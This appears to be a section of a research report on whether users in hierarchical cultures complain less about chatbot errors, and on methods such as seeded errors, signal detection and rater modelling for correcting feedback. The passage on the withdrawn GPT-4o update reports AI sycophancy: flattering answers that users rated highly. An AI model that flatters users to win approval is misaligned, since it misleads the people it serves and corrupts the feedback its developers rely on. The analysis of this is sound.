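Premise 5 is that people in high power-distance countries complain less about wrong answers, so developers underestimate how often their models fail there. Few users anywhere report a bad answer, so even a modest national difference in willingness to report could distort comparisons of failure rates between countries.

### What users leave behind

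*TRACE* (2026) describes an automatic detector of dissatisfied users and classifies its signals as explicit or implicit. The explicit signals are a thumbs-down, a technical failure such as a timeout, and abruptly leaving the session. The implicit ones are correcting the chatbot or rephrasing a request ("I meant..."), repeating a question in different words, expressing frustration, and suddenly changing the subject.

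Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted similar signals in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant.

| Signal | Times found |
|---|---|
| User repeats the request | 10,337 |
| User rephrases the request | 4,773 |
| User moves on too fast to have read the answer | 756 |
| User complains in words | 199 |
| User dismisses the answer | 187 |
| User clicks "dislike" | 65 |

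Users made about three written complaints and 230 repeated or rephrased requests for every click on "dislike". Professional programmers also rarely click to rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 0.6% of its answers.

Repeated and rephrased requests are plentiful but ambiguous, since someone who asks for a poem twice may want two poems. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) tested how well users' words reveal dissatisfaction, using chats in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. In the English chats, 17.8% of users' messages followed such an answer. Software ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow one, and the best methods scored about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. The messages therefore contained some clues, but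 many dissatisfied users gave little sign of their dissatisfaction.

The clues also seemed to differ between languages. In English, some methods worked better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, because dissatisfied users often changed their style. The comparison did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but the researchers had only 6 to 26 conversations in each of these languages, far too few to establish a cultural difference. Developers could also misread a correction as dissatisfaction. One Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but did not mark its answer as dissatisfying, while an English-speaking user who wrote only "5 more" was dissatisfied.

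If a developer uses English chats to build a detector for user dissatisfaction, the detector may miss much of it in Japanese chats. The developer could then mistake the low count for a sign of deference.

Asking an AI to judge the chats has a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues had 26 language models guess whether real users had reacted well or badly to an answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good reactions but only 62% of the bad ones. A model the researchers trained on user feedback recognised 72% of the bad ones.

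When a user leaves a chat, the signal is the hardest to interpret, because satisfied users leave too. *Feedback by Design* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people, found that inexperienced users often abandoned unsatisfactory chats because they didn't know they could give feedback. One said ChatGPT had never asked for any. A country with many new users may produce few complaints for this reason alone.

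### Splitting the complaint rate into three parts

A failure produces a complaint only if the user notices it and then decides to report it:

Complaint rate = failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The chance of reporting here means the chance among users who have noticed the failure. The figures below are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fail | 2% | 4% |
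| Failures that users notice | 50% | 50% |
| Noticed failures that users report | 20% | 5% |
| Complaint rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Country B has twice as many failures as Country A but half as many complaints. A developer who ranked the countries by complaints would wrongly conclude that the model worked better in B.

A user who defers to the chatbot as an authority may check its answers less, notice fewer mistakes, and be reluctant to report those she does notice. But people also miss mistakes because they don't know the subject, and fail to report them because they are busy or can't find the feedback button. The complaint rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes. To tell them apart, a developer needs cases where it already knows the answer is wrong, as in tests with seeded errors.

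Changes within one country are easier to interpret than differences between countries. If users in country B keep noticing and reporting failures at the same rates, twice as many failures will still produce twice as many complaints. But because they report a smaller share of the failures they notice, a developer has to wait longer to be sure of the increase. Suppose complaints arrive independently and the developer investigates when they exceed their usual number by three standard deviations. To detect a doubling, it needs enough answers to produce nine complaints under normal conditions. That is 9,000 answers in country B, compared with 2,250 if users there reported 20% of the failures they noticed. The delay would hardly matter in a country with millions of users, but it could matter for a language that few people use with the chatbot.

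The formula also leaves out complaints about correct answers. If users in both countries object to one correct answer in a thousand, the complaint rates become about 0.3% in A and 0.2% in B, and about a third of the complaints in A and half of those in B would be mistaken. Mistaken complaints make up a larger share of the total where people rarely report real failures.

### Questioning Claude in six languages

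*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the best available evidence on whether users challenge a chatbot less in some languages than in others. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. An AI classifier checked each conversation for eleven behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled AI use, including questioning Claude's reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context.

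The conversations were in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German, and the rates of most behaviours varied by 3 percentage points or less across these languages. Power distance scores for the main countries where people speak these languages range from 35 in Germany to 80 in China. If high power distance strongly discouraged people from challenging an AI, Chinese speakers should have questioned Claude much less than German speakers. Power distance therefore seems unlikely to have a large effect on most of these behaviours, at least among the people who had these conversations.

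A smaller effect could still matter, because 3 percentage points is a large difference for a rare behaviour, though a small one for a common behaviour such as refining the work over several messages (85.7% of conversations). If users questioned Claude in 13% of German conversations and 10% of Chinese ones, Chinese speakers would be questioning it almost a quarter less often. Anthropic also doesn't say which behaviours varied by more than 3 points, so questioning Claude's reasoning could be one of them.

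The number of conversations in each language also matters, but the report doesn't give it. If 300 were in Japanese and users questioned Claude in 15% of them, the standard error would be about two points. A real difference of three or four points between languages could then easily go undetected, and one of that size could easily appear by chance.

Language is also only a rough stand-in for culture. Grouping users by language puts Spain with Latin America, and the United States with India, which has the second-largest share of Claude use and a much higher power distance score than the United States. Many Indians probably write to Claude in English. If so, the language comparison would hide any difference between them and Americans.

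The choice of conversations may also hide deference. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who asked one question and accepted the answer, the group in which one would most expect to find deferential users. Anthropic adds that its sample probably contains many early adopters who are already comfortable with AI. Early adopters in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries are. The researchers also did not establish which of Claude's answers were wrong. A user who asks Claude to explain its reasoning may be curious rather than doubtful, and if a user checks a fact elsewhere, the conversation won't show it.

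Differences by type of output were at least as large as most of the differences between languages. When Claude created a document, an app, code or something similar, users were 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have trusted work that looked finished, or tested it outside the chat. Either way, comparisons between countries have to take into account what people use the chatbot for.

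### Delegating decisions in India

Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) compares 58,098 Indian conversations from a week in November 2025 with a worldwide sample of 975,160. On a scale from 1 (no delegation) to 5 (extreme delegation), Indian users averaged 3.60 for how much decision-making they left to Claude, and users worldwide averaged 3.38. The difference is in the direction one would expect if people in a country with high power distance deferred more to AI, but the tasks they use Claude for may also affect the scores.

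But Indian users also brought different work.

| | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related use | 51.3% | 46% |
| Time the tasks would take without AI | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Tasks a person could complete alone | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| Average delegation score | 3.60 | 3.38 |

Software made up 45.2% of the tasks in India, the highest share of any country. A programmer can ask Claude to write a whole function and then run it to see if it works, so she can safely leave more decisions to Claude than someone who wants advice on a divorce can. Anthropic did not adjust the delegation scores for such differences between tasks.

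Tasks may not explain everything, though. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, an earlier report, adjusted for them when comparing countries and still found that people in places with little Claude use per person were more likely to hand over complete tasks, while people in high-use places more often worked through a task with Claude or used it to learn. India ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per person, so it may share this pattern. Use per person is closely related to income, which is linked to power distance, so inexperience with AI, lower income and acceptance of hierarchy are all possible reasons for the remaining difference.

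Delegation is also a poor measure of deference, because people delegate to assistants as well as to authorities. The India brief does not report how often users rejected or corrected what Claude produced.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a more direct measure, authority projection, which means treating the AI as an authority that gives superior or final guidance. In moderate cases, users regularly place its judgement above their own, for example by telling it that it knows better than they do. Severe cases made up well under one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations studied, all from December 2025. Among conversations where Claude could have distorted someone's beliefs or decisions, signs that it had done so were more common when authority projection was stronger. The main results are not broken down by country, but a developer could compare authority projection between countries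 and check whether users complain less where it is higher.

### Complaints about shops and services

Consumer research offers more direct support for premise 5. In *Status, National Culture and Customers' Propensity to Complain*, Luria, Levanon and colleagues (2015) analysed 2003 interviews with 8,479 people in 12 Western European countries. Interviewers asked whether people had complained, or would complain, to the seller when they had reason to. The share who said yes ranged from 37% in Belgium to over 60% in countries such as Denmark and Ireland.

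People in countries with higher power distance were less likely to say they would complain. The estimates imply that if 60% of customers would complain in a country with Denmark's score of 18, about 44% would in an otherwise similar country with France's score of 68. Using scores from the GLOBE project instead of Hofstede's produced largely the same pattern. The samples were nationally representative, so this is better evidence about whole populations than studies of students or raters.

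However, the same countries also tended to score high on uncertainty avoidance, and Luria and colleagues estimated the effects of the two traits in separate models. As a rough check, we can adjust for uncertainty avoidance using the national figures they report. This shrinks the correlation between power distance and willingness to complain from −0.77 to about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 countries. Uncertainty avoidance on its own has a correlation of −0.90 with willingness to complain. Perhaps people hold back because they don't know how the seller will react, rather than because they regard the seller as a superior.

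The study also asked customers if they had ever had to complain, which was intended to measure whether they recognised problems. The answers combine the first two factors of the complaint formula. Only 23% of Dutch respondents said yes, the lowest share of all, although 61% were willing to complain. Dutch shops may have made fewer mistakes, or Dutch customers may have noticed fewer, and the survey doesn't show which. Developers who see few complaints from a country face the same problem.

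Customers may also stay silent because complaining doesn't work. Blodgett, Bakir and colleagues (2015), in *Customer Complaint Behavior*, compared 68 Indians living in the United States with 72 living in India. The two groups did not differ significantly in power distance or four other cultural values. Each person imagined problems such as a new shirt whose stitching came undone and rated the chance that the shop would give a refund. The average rating was 5.76 in the United States and 3.07 in India.

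In a separate study, the researchers asked 25 Indians living in the United States what they would do about an unsatisfactory purchase in each country. More than half said they would be less likely to try to return it in India, mainly because shops there seldom give refunds. Since the same people answered for both countries, their upbringing doesn't explain the difference. The samples were small, and the larger comparison measured what people expected from the shop, not whether they complained. Still, the results suggest that studies comparing Indian with American customers may mistake the effect of return policies for an effect of culture.

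Users don't get a refund for pressing a chatbot's thumbs-down button in any country. National differences in how often people complain that result from return policies should therefore disappear when people use chatbots, unless bad experiences with shops have taught them that complaining is pointless. People can also learn this from using chatbots. When Hong and colleagues examined 2,000 complaints to the Chinese assistant, over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

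Other people's presence also affects whether diners complain in a restaurant. In *How does social distance impact customers' complaint intentions?*, Americans dining with family were more likely to complain than Chinese diners with family, but the difference between the nationalities depended on whether family or strangers were present. People usually correct a chatbot with no one else present, so these results may not apply.

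App reviews are closer to chatbot feedback, since people write them alone and about software. *Does Culture Matter?* (2021) collected 647,141 reviews from eight countries and examined a sample of 3,120. It found that individualism and uncertainty avoidance were both related to the kind of feedback people gave. It did not test power distance, so the result makes it plausible that culture affects feedback on software but doesn't show that hierarchy is the reason.

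### Reporting errors in hospitals

Hospitals have a clearer hierarchy than shops, and staff often have to report mistakes by people above them. *The mediating role of power distance and fear of negative evaluation* (Baspinar, Katran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 705 doctors and nurses at five hospitals in Istanbul. In the previous year, 52% had witnessed a medical error by a doctor or nurse. On a 16-item questionnaire, only 4.5% showed a positive attitude to medical errors and reporting them.

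In a questionnaire study by Baspinar and colleagues, staff who accepted hierarchy more had slightly more favourable attitudes to reporting, as did staff who were more afraid of negative evaluation. Attitudes to reporting had correlations of 0.12 to 0.22 with four aspects of power distance and 0.18 with fear of negative evaluation. These correlations are weak, and even the strongest explains only 5% of the variation in attitudes. Because they are all positive, they do not support the study's conclusion that hierarchy and fear of a bad impression discourage reporting.

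Response style could have produced this result, since most items on the questionnaires were worded in the same direction. Staff who respect authority may also respect the rule that they must report errors. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and it measured attitudes rather than actual error reports.

Other hospital research does fit premise 5. Baspinar and colleagues cite a survey of 106 resident physicians, in which those who perceived greater power distance felt less safe speaking up, and those who felt less safe were less willing to report errors. But a resident who reports a senior doctor has to keep working with that doctor, and a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down takes no comparable risk. Hospital staff are probably a better comparison for paid raters who disagree with a requester than for people using a chatbot at home.

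### Failures that users like

People can also fail to complain because they enjoy the fault. This happened in the small-scale test of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added in a later, longer account that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy.

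The complaint formula helps explain why the problem did not show up in ratings. Suppose 10% of answers are too flattering, but only 2% of the users who receive one consider the flattery a fault, and 20% of those report it. The complaint rate is then 0.04%, a fifth of the rate in country A, even though the failure rate is five times as high. Users who enjoy the flattery may also click thumbs-up, so the failure can raise the model's overall rating.

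An experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar preference. People discussed various topics with AI systems that had different personalities and rated them for respect on a five-point scale. An objective system averaged 3.66 and the most sycophantic one 4.47. The discussions were about equally long, at 3.6 and 3.3 exchanges respectively, so a developer who tracked only conversation length would have noticed little of this preference.

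*Who's in Charge?* found that users also tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that could have distorted their beliefs or decisions. Some people later told Claude they regretted following its advice, but others may have regretted it and never returned to the chat. Ratings given straight after an answer can't capture later regret.

OpenAI did not attribute the misleading ratings to any country or culture, and its accounts give no figures by country. Flattery can please people whether or not they accept hierarchy. User signals did help OpenAI to recognise the problem after the full release. The company has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. Adjusting complaint rates for countries where people seldom complain would not, by itself, have revealed a fault that most users did not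 want to report.

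## Telling deference from real agreement, and correcting for it

To correct ratings for deference, a developer needs some idea of what people would have said without it. This is easy for the Euro 2024 question because Spain won, so anyone who approves the England answer has approved a mistake. Many of the answers people rate can't be checked against a known correct answer in this way.

### Errors, tastes and a case in between

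A rating can be distorted only if there is a right answer or a true preference for it to depart from. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), for example, asks whether training on comparisons produces models that satisfy users on average, a question that makes sense only if each user has preferences to satisfy.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and she prefers an answer that tells her to take it over one that sets out the considerations. She may simply like firm advice. Growing up in a hierarchical society may explain this taste, but upbringing shapes everyone's tastes, and a developer who "corrected" her choice would replace her preference with its own. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and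 ethical judgements, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

She may still have missed an error in the answer she chose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less. If the firm answer gets the city's rents wrong and she doesn't notice, the developer should correct the rents but keep the answer firm.

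An experiment in Bangalore is harder to classify. For *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 rickshaw drivers and university students, who watched a short music video on two identical phones and said which looked better. In one part of the study, one phone played a visibly blurred and jerky copy. When the interviewer had no connection with either phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad copy. When a foreign interviewer said, through a translator, that the phone playing the bad copy used her new video player, 27 of 50 preferred it. With a local interviewer, 18 did.

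Many participants gave detailed reasons for their choices, and Dell and colleagues concluded that they seemed to believe the interviewer's version was better. The drivers' answers may therefore have been sincere, not just polite, but they were still poor evidence about the video.

One way to decide such cases is to remove the cue and ask again. Most of the drivers' preference for the bad copy disappears without the interviewer's claim, so that part was a response to her rather than to the picture. If the woman with the job offer still prefers the firm answer after the developer removes a label such as "recommended by experts", her preference is more likely to reflect her own taste. This test fails when the source is a good reason for the preference. A patient who trusts advice more because a doctor has checked it is using relevant information, whereas the interviewer's link to a phone is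 not evidence of its picture quality.

### Preferences that people form while rating

Some raters have no settled preference that deference could distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is an opinion the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing instruction. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, reflects something reasonably stable about the rater.

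The researchers looked for the first three in PRISM, where some people rated the same exchange more than once. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers found 44 cases in which scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Many comparisons of a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one probably record real preferences.

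People may not recognise their own choices. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants failed to notice 91% of the time when the researcher secretly swapped their stated preference for the other option.

If a rater has no view on which of two greetings is better, a hint from the requester may decide her answer, and she can follow it without overriding her own judgement. Asking her again won't necessarily reveal this deference, because a rater who always follows the hint will answer consistently. A retest with the same hint only detects wavering. To detect steady deference, the developer has to change the hint between the two occasions.

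Retests are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 to 8% of items adds 5 to 10% to the cost, or about $250 on a $5,000 project. But each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items for a reliable score.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the values in the data. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. When they drew panels of five only from this half, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts. They measured consistency by how little a rater's scores varied within a theme, compared with her scores overall. A rater who carefully separates mild from dangerous prompts on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer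 couldn't screen for it by nationality or background.

### Measuring how readily people object

For factual errors, a developer can measure a rater's ability to see mistakes separately from her readiness to report them. The rater reviews some outputs with seeded errors, which are known mistakes the developer has planted, and others known to be correct. The developer then uses signal detection theory to calculate a score for ability and a score for readiness from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of errors that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she flags.

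The theory assumes that every output makes the rater more or less suspicious. Her suspicion varies along a bell curve for correct outputs and along another, further to the right, for wrong ones. She objects when it passes some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the threshold score shows how far her cut-off lies above the point halfway between them:

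Sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Group two | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Group three | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |

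Groups two and three miss the same number of errors for different reasons. Group two recognizes errors as accurately as group one but objects less readily, as one would expect of deferential raters. Group three objects as readily as group one but is worse at telling errors from correct output. Training in the subject might help group three, but group two needs a reason to object to the errors it already recognizes.

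The two groups would look identical without the false-alarm rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, but the test did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have caught all 100. The seven errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Tests of human raters should include omissions too, since a missing warning can do as much harm as a false statement.

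A high threshold can have causes other than deference. Group two might fear a pay cut or have to write a long explanation for each objection. It might also expect errors to be rare, in which case a high threshold is sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated outputs appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A developer should therefore compare thresholds only between people doing the same task under the same conditions.

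Scores for individuals also need many items. A rater who flags all four errors she sees and no correct outputs has rates of 100% and 0%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does. This would lower her rate for errors to 90%, but the adjusted score is still very uncertain. Even with 20 wrong and 20 correct items, the standard error of the threshold would be about 0.25 for a typical member of group one and 0.31 for a typical member of group two. The gap of 0.59 would be clear between two large groups but not between two people.

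A developer can also use the two rates to correct its estimate of how often a model fails. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong. Group one will flag 13.5% of all outputs and group two only 5.9%, so the model seems to fail more than twice as often for group one. Subtracting each group's false-alarm rate from the share of outputs it flags, then dividing by H − F, gives 5% for both. The correction keeps everyone's judgements, but it works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A company also can't responsibly plant false answers in ordinary users' chats to measure their rates.

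### Changing what raters see

A rater who judges before seeing the AI's answer cannot defer to it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of AI suggestions with 410 people who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. When people worked alone, their majority decisions matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw those labels first, their decisions matched 81 to 87%. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Assigning themes requires interpretation, so some of the extra agreement may reflect real improvements. But it also made GPT-4 look much more accurate when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels.

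People working alone spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for people given GPT-4's suggestions, although the second group also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets from tasks with right answers, such as judging skin lesions, fake videos and news headlines. Their results imply that seeing the AI's advice made people about 5 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and 5 points less accurate when it was wrong. People were not especially deferential, since those who disagreed with correct advice changed their minds only 34% of the time.

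Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and an AI judge separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. This was 4.45 points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. It was also 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. For collecting feedback, it seems better to keep the first person's unaided judgement and examine the disagreements. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will use the advice well. People decided first in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), but the further measures that researchers tried had mixed results. Chatbot users often can't decide first, because they are asking about something they don't know.

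Developers can easily hide a source that raters might defer to, but they have to choose the right one. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether the screen said "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated, so hiding such a label could make raters more lenient towards the AI. Hiding which answer the requester prefers may help more, since the drivers in Bangalore mostly chose the better video once the interviewer had no stake in either.

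Forced choice stops raters from calling two answers equal to avoid objecting to one. When a local interviewer showed drivers identical videos, 22 of 50 said they looked the same. Dell and colleagues suspect that some of these drivers would otherwise have chosen the video that wasn't the interviewer's. Middle options may also encourage agreement on rating scales. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that adding a neutral point increased people's net tendency to agree. But forced choice also makes raters with no opinion pick a side, so the data include preferences they don't hold. A developer could offer separate options for "no preference" and "both are wrong", so that raters can report either view without choosing an answer.

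### Making objections easier

Raters who want to please the requester will search harder if the instructions ask for the worst mistake in each answer, but they will also raise more false alarms. Suppose this instruction lowers group two's threshold to that of group one, and 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Group two would catch 40 errors instead of 30, but it would flag 95 correct outputs instead of about 29. More than two thirds of its objections would be mistaken, and someone would have to check every objection. The instruction may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for football results.

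There is little evidence on asking people for faults, but one small experiment shows that who asks can matter. In *Culture and International Usability Testing*, Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones put design faults into a charity's website and had 16 Indian graduate students in the United States try it. An Indian interviewer then questioned half of the students, and an American interviewer asked the other half the same questions. The students who spoke to the Indian interviewer reported more problems and rated the site lower.

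Both groups had the same average score on a power distance questionnaire, so a difference in that trait does not explain the result. The students may have deferred more to the American, or felt that an Indian would understand remarks about the colours of the Indian flag. There were two interviewers with eight students each, so the difference could also come from the interviewers' personalities.

Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones suggest that people might be less inhibited if they wrote down the problems they found, but did not test this. Making these reports anonymous should help most where raters fear losing work, but it also makes it harder to pay raters for good objections or measure their individual thresholds. The platform could keep the names and give the requester only code numbers, though this protects raters only if the platform doesn't punish disagreement. Chatbot users already report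 mostly to a machine, so anonymity would probably change less for them.

### Checking the questions and modelling the raters

Raters can also disagree because they understand a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. If such interpretations differ between countries, the resulting gap in ratings may be mistaken for deference.

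Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying opinion or ability give the same pattern of answers whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. A common way to test for it is to match people from two groups by overall score and look for individual items on which they still differ. If Brazilians and Americans with equal scores differ sharply on an item about Euro 2024, the item probably measures interest in football.

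Such tests miss deference that lowers the chance of an objection equally on every item, because deferential raters then get lower overall scores and no single item stands out. A developer would still need seeded errors and false-alarm rates to detect these raters' higher threshold for objecting. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a full programme, with tests across groups and interviews about how raters understand the questions, would add 50% or more to the annotation budget.

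Another remedy is to model each rater's habits. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains two standard methods. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each rater gives each label when the true label is, say, "wrong". It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses them to estimate the raters' error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats. GLAD also accounts for some items being harder than others. Both methods can use the developer's existing ratings, provided several people judged the same items.

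But these models estimate the truth from the raters' judgements. As *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out, they treat a rater as reliable if she agrees with the consensus. They can therefore penalise the only rater who checked the facts, as can NVIDIA's rule of keeping the judgements that agree most closely. Adding seeded errors with fixed labels would help, because the model could then learn that she catches mistakes the others miss.

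### Weighting by country or by performance

A developer who believed the claim about hierarchy might give less weight to approvals from raters in countries with high power distance. People within a country vary so much that this simple, inexpensive adjustment would often discount the wrong person. For example, an approval from an Indian rater who checks every fact would count for less than one from a careless American. The developer could also mistake the effects of insecure contracts for those of culture.

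A rater's own performance is a much better guide to her threshold than her country is. If each rater judges 20 seeded errors and 20 correct outputs, the standard error of her measured threshold is about 0.25. If raters' true thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.3, measured thresholds would account for about 59% of the variation in true thresholds (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.25²)). Country accounted for at most 21% of the variation in cultural values, and its share of the variation in thresholds could be smaller.

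Because the individual measurement is noisy, the developer shouldn't rely on it alone. Raj uses a standard method called shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average. In this example, the rater's own result would get 59% of the weight and the average 41%. If the developer used her country's average, her nationality would again affect her estimate, though less as she completed more items. Using the average of all raters on the same task avoids this, but makes the estimates slightly less accurate if countries really differ.

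Either kind of weighting can suppress real differences in values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the personal advice of three AI systems with what people in each country say they believe. The advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on a five-point scale, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. This gap would probably grow if a developer gave Nigerian raters less weight on the assumption that they were deferential. The study also shows that such assumptions are unreliable, because the bias ran the other way on questions about authority at work.

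Weighting raters by performance is fairer but not neutral, since the most consistent raters in PluriHarms were also the strictest. A rater's good record at spotting false dates is a reason to trust her about dates, but much less of a reason to prefer her views on marriage. Developers should therefore use these weights only for factual errors. On questions of taste or morals, they could report how groups differ instead of averaging their ratings.

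### A study that would test the whole claim

Parts of the necessary study already exist, but nobody in the research described here has put them together. Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones combined planted faults with personal power distance scores, Dell and colleagues varied a cue about authority, and Gao and colleagues ran an experiment in two countries that randomised information about an AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a quiz experiment that mixed a chatbot's false answers with correct ones and measured both sensitivity and response bias.

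The choice of countries should separate power distance from individualism. The Philippines, France, Costa Rica and Britain would work because they cover all four combinations of high and low scores on the two. All raters would work in their own language, under the same contract and for pay of similar local value. They would know that their answers could not affect their pay. They would also complete a power distance questionnaire with balanced items.

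The study would then proceed in five steps.

1. Raters answer factual questions without AI. This shows which facts each of them knows.
2. A week later, they check AI answers to the same questions and to some new ones. Half of the answers contain seeded errors, including omissions. The new questions show whether the first step changed their behaviour.
3. Software randomly attaches a cue to each answer. Some cues concern the AI ("approved by leading experts" or "an early prototype"), and others concern the requester ("our team is pleased with this answer" or nothing).
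4. Raters also choose between pairs of answers. The researchers train one reward model on the choices of people with high power distance scores and another on an equal number from people with low scores, then compare how often each prefers a wrong answer.
5. Raters use a chatbot for harmless tasks, with a feedback button that they may ignore. Some answers contain errors, which the researchers reveal afterwards.

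The clearest sign of deference would be a rater who knew in the first week that Spain had won, but in the second week accepted the answer that England had won, and did so only when experts had supposedly approved it. The overall pattern of results would help separate the possible causes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Cues about the AI's authority raise thresholds, especially among people with high power distance scores | Deference to the AI, as premises 2 and 3 state |
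| Only cues about the requester raise thresholds | Deference to the employer, not to the AI |
| Thresholds differ between countries, but personal scores and cues make no difference | Something else about the countries, such as how people phrase objections |
| Sensitivity differs between countries, but thresholds do not | Differences in knowledge or care |

The fourth and fifth steps test premises 4 and 5 directly. If people with high scores had higher thresholds but the two reward models made the same mistakes, premise 3 would be true and premise 4 false for this kind of data.

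The study would have to be large, because the effect may be small. If the true correlation between power distance and threshold is 0.1, and each rater checks 40 answers without cues, noise in the threshold estimates would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.08. The study would need roughly 1,300 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Paying each rater for two hours at PRISM's rate of £9 an hour would cost about £24,000, which is little for an AI developer. Testing whether cues affect some people more than others would take several times as many raters, but a developer could collect much of that data by mixing seeded errors and randomised cues into rating work it already pays for.
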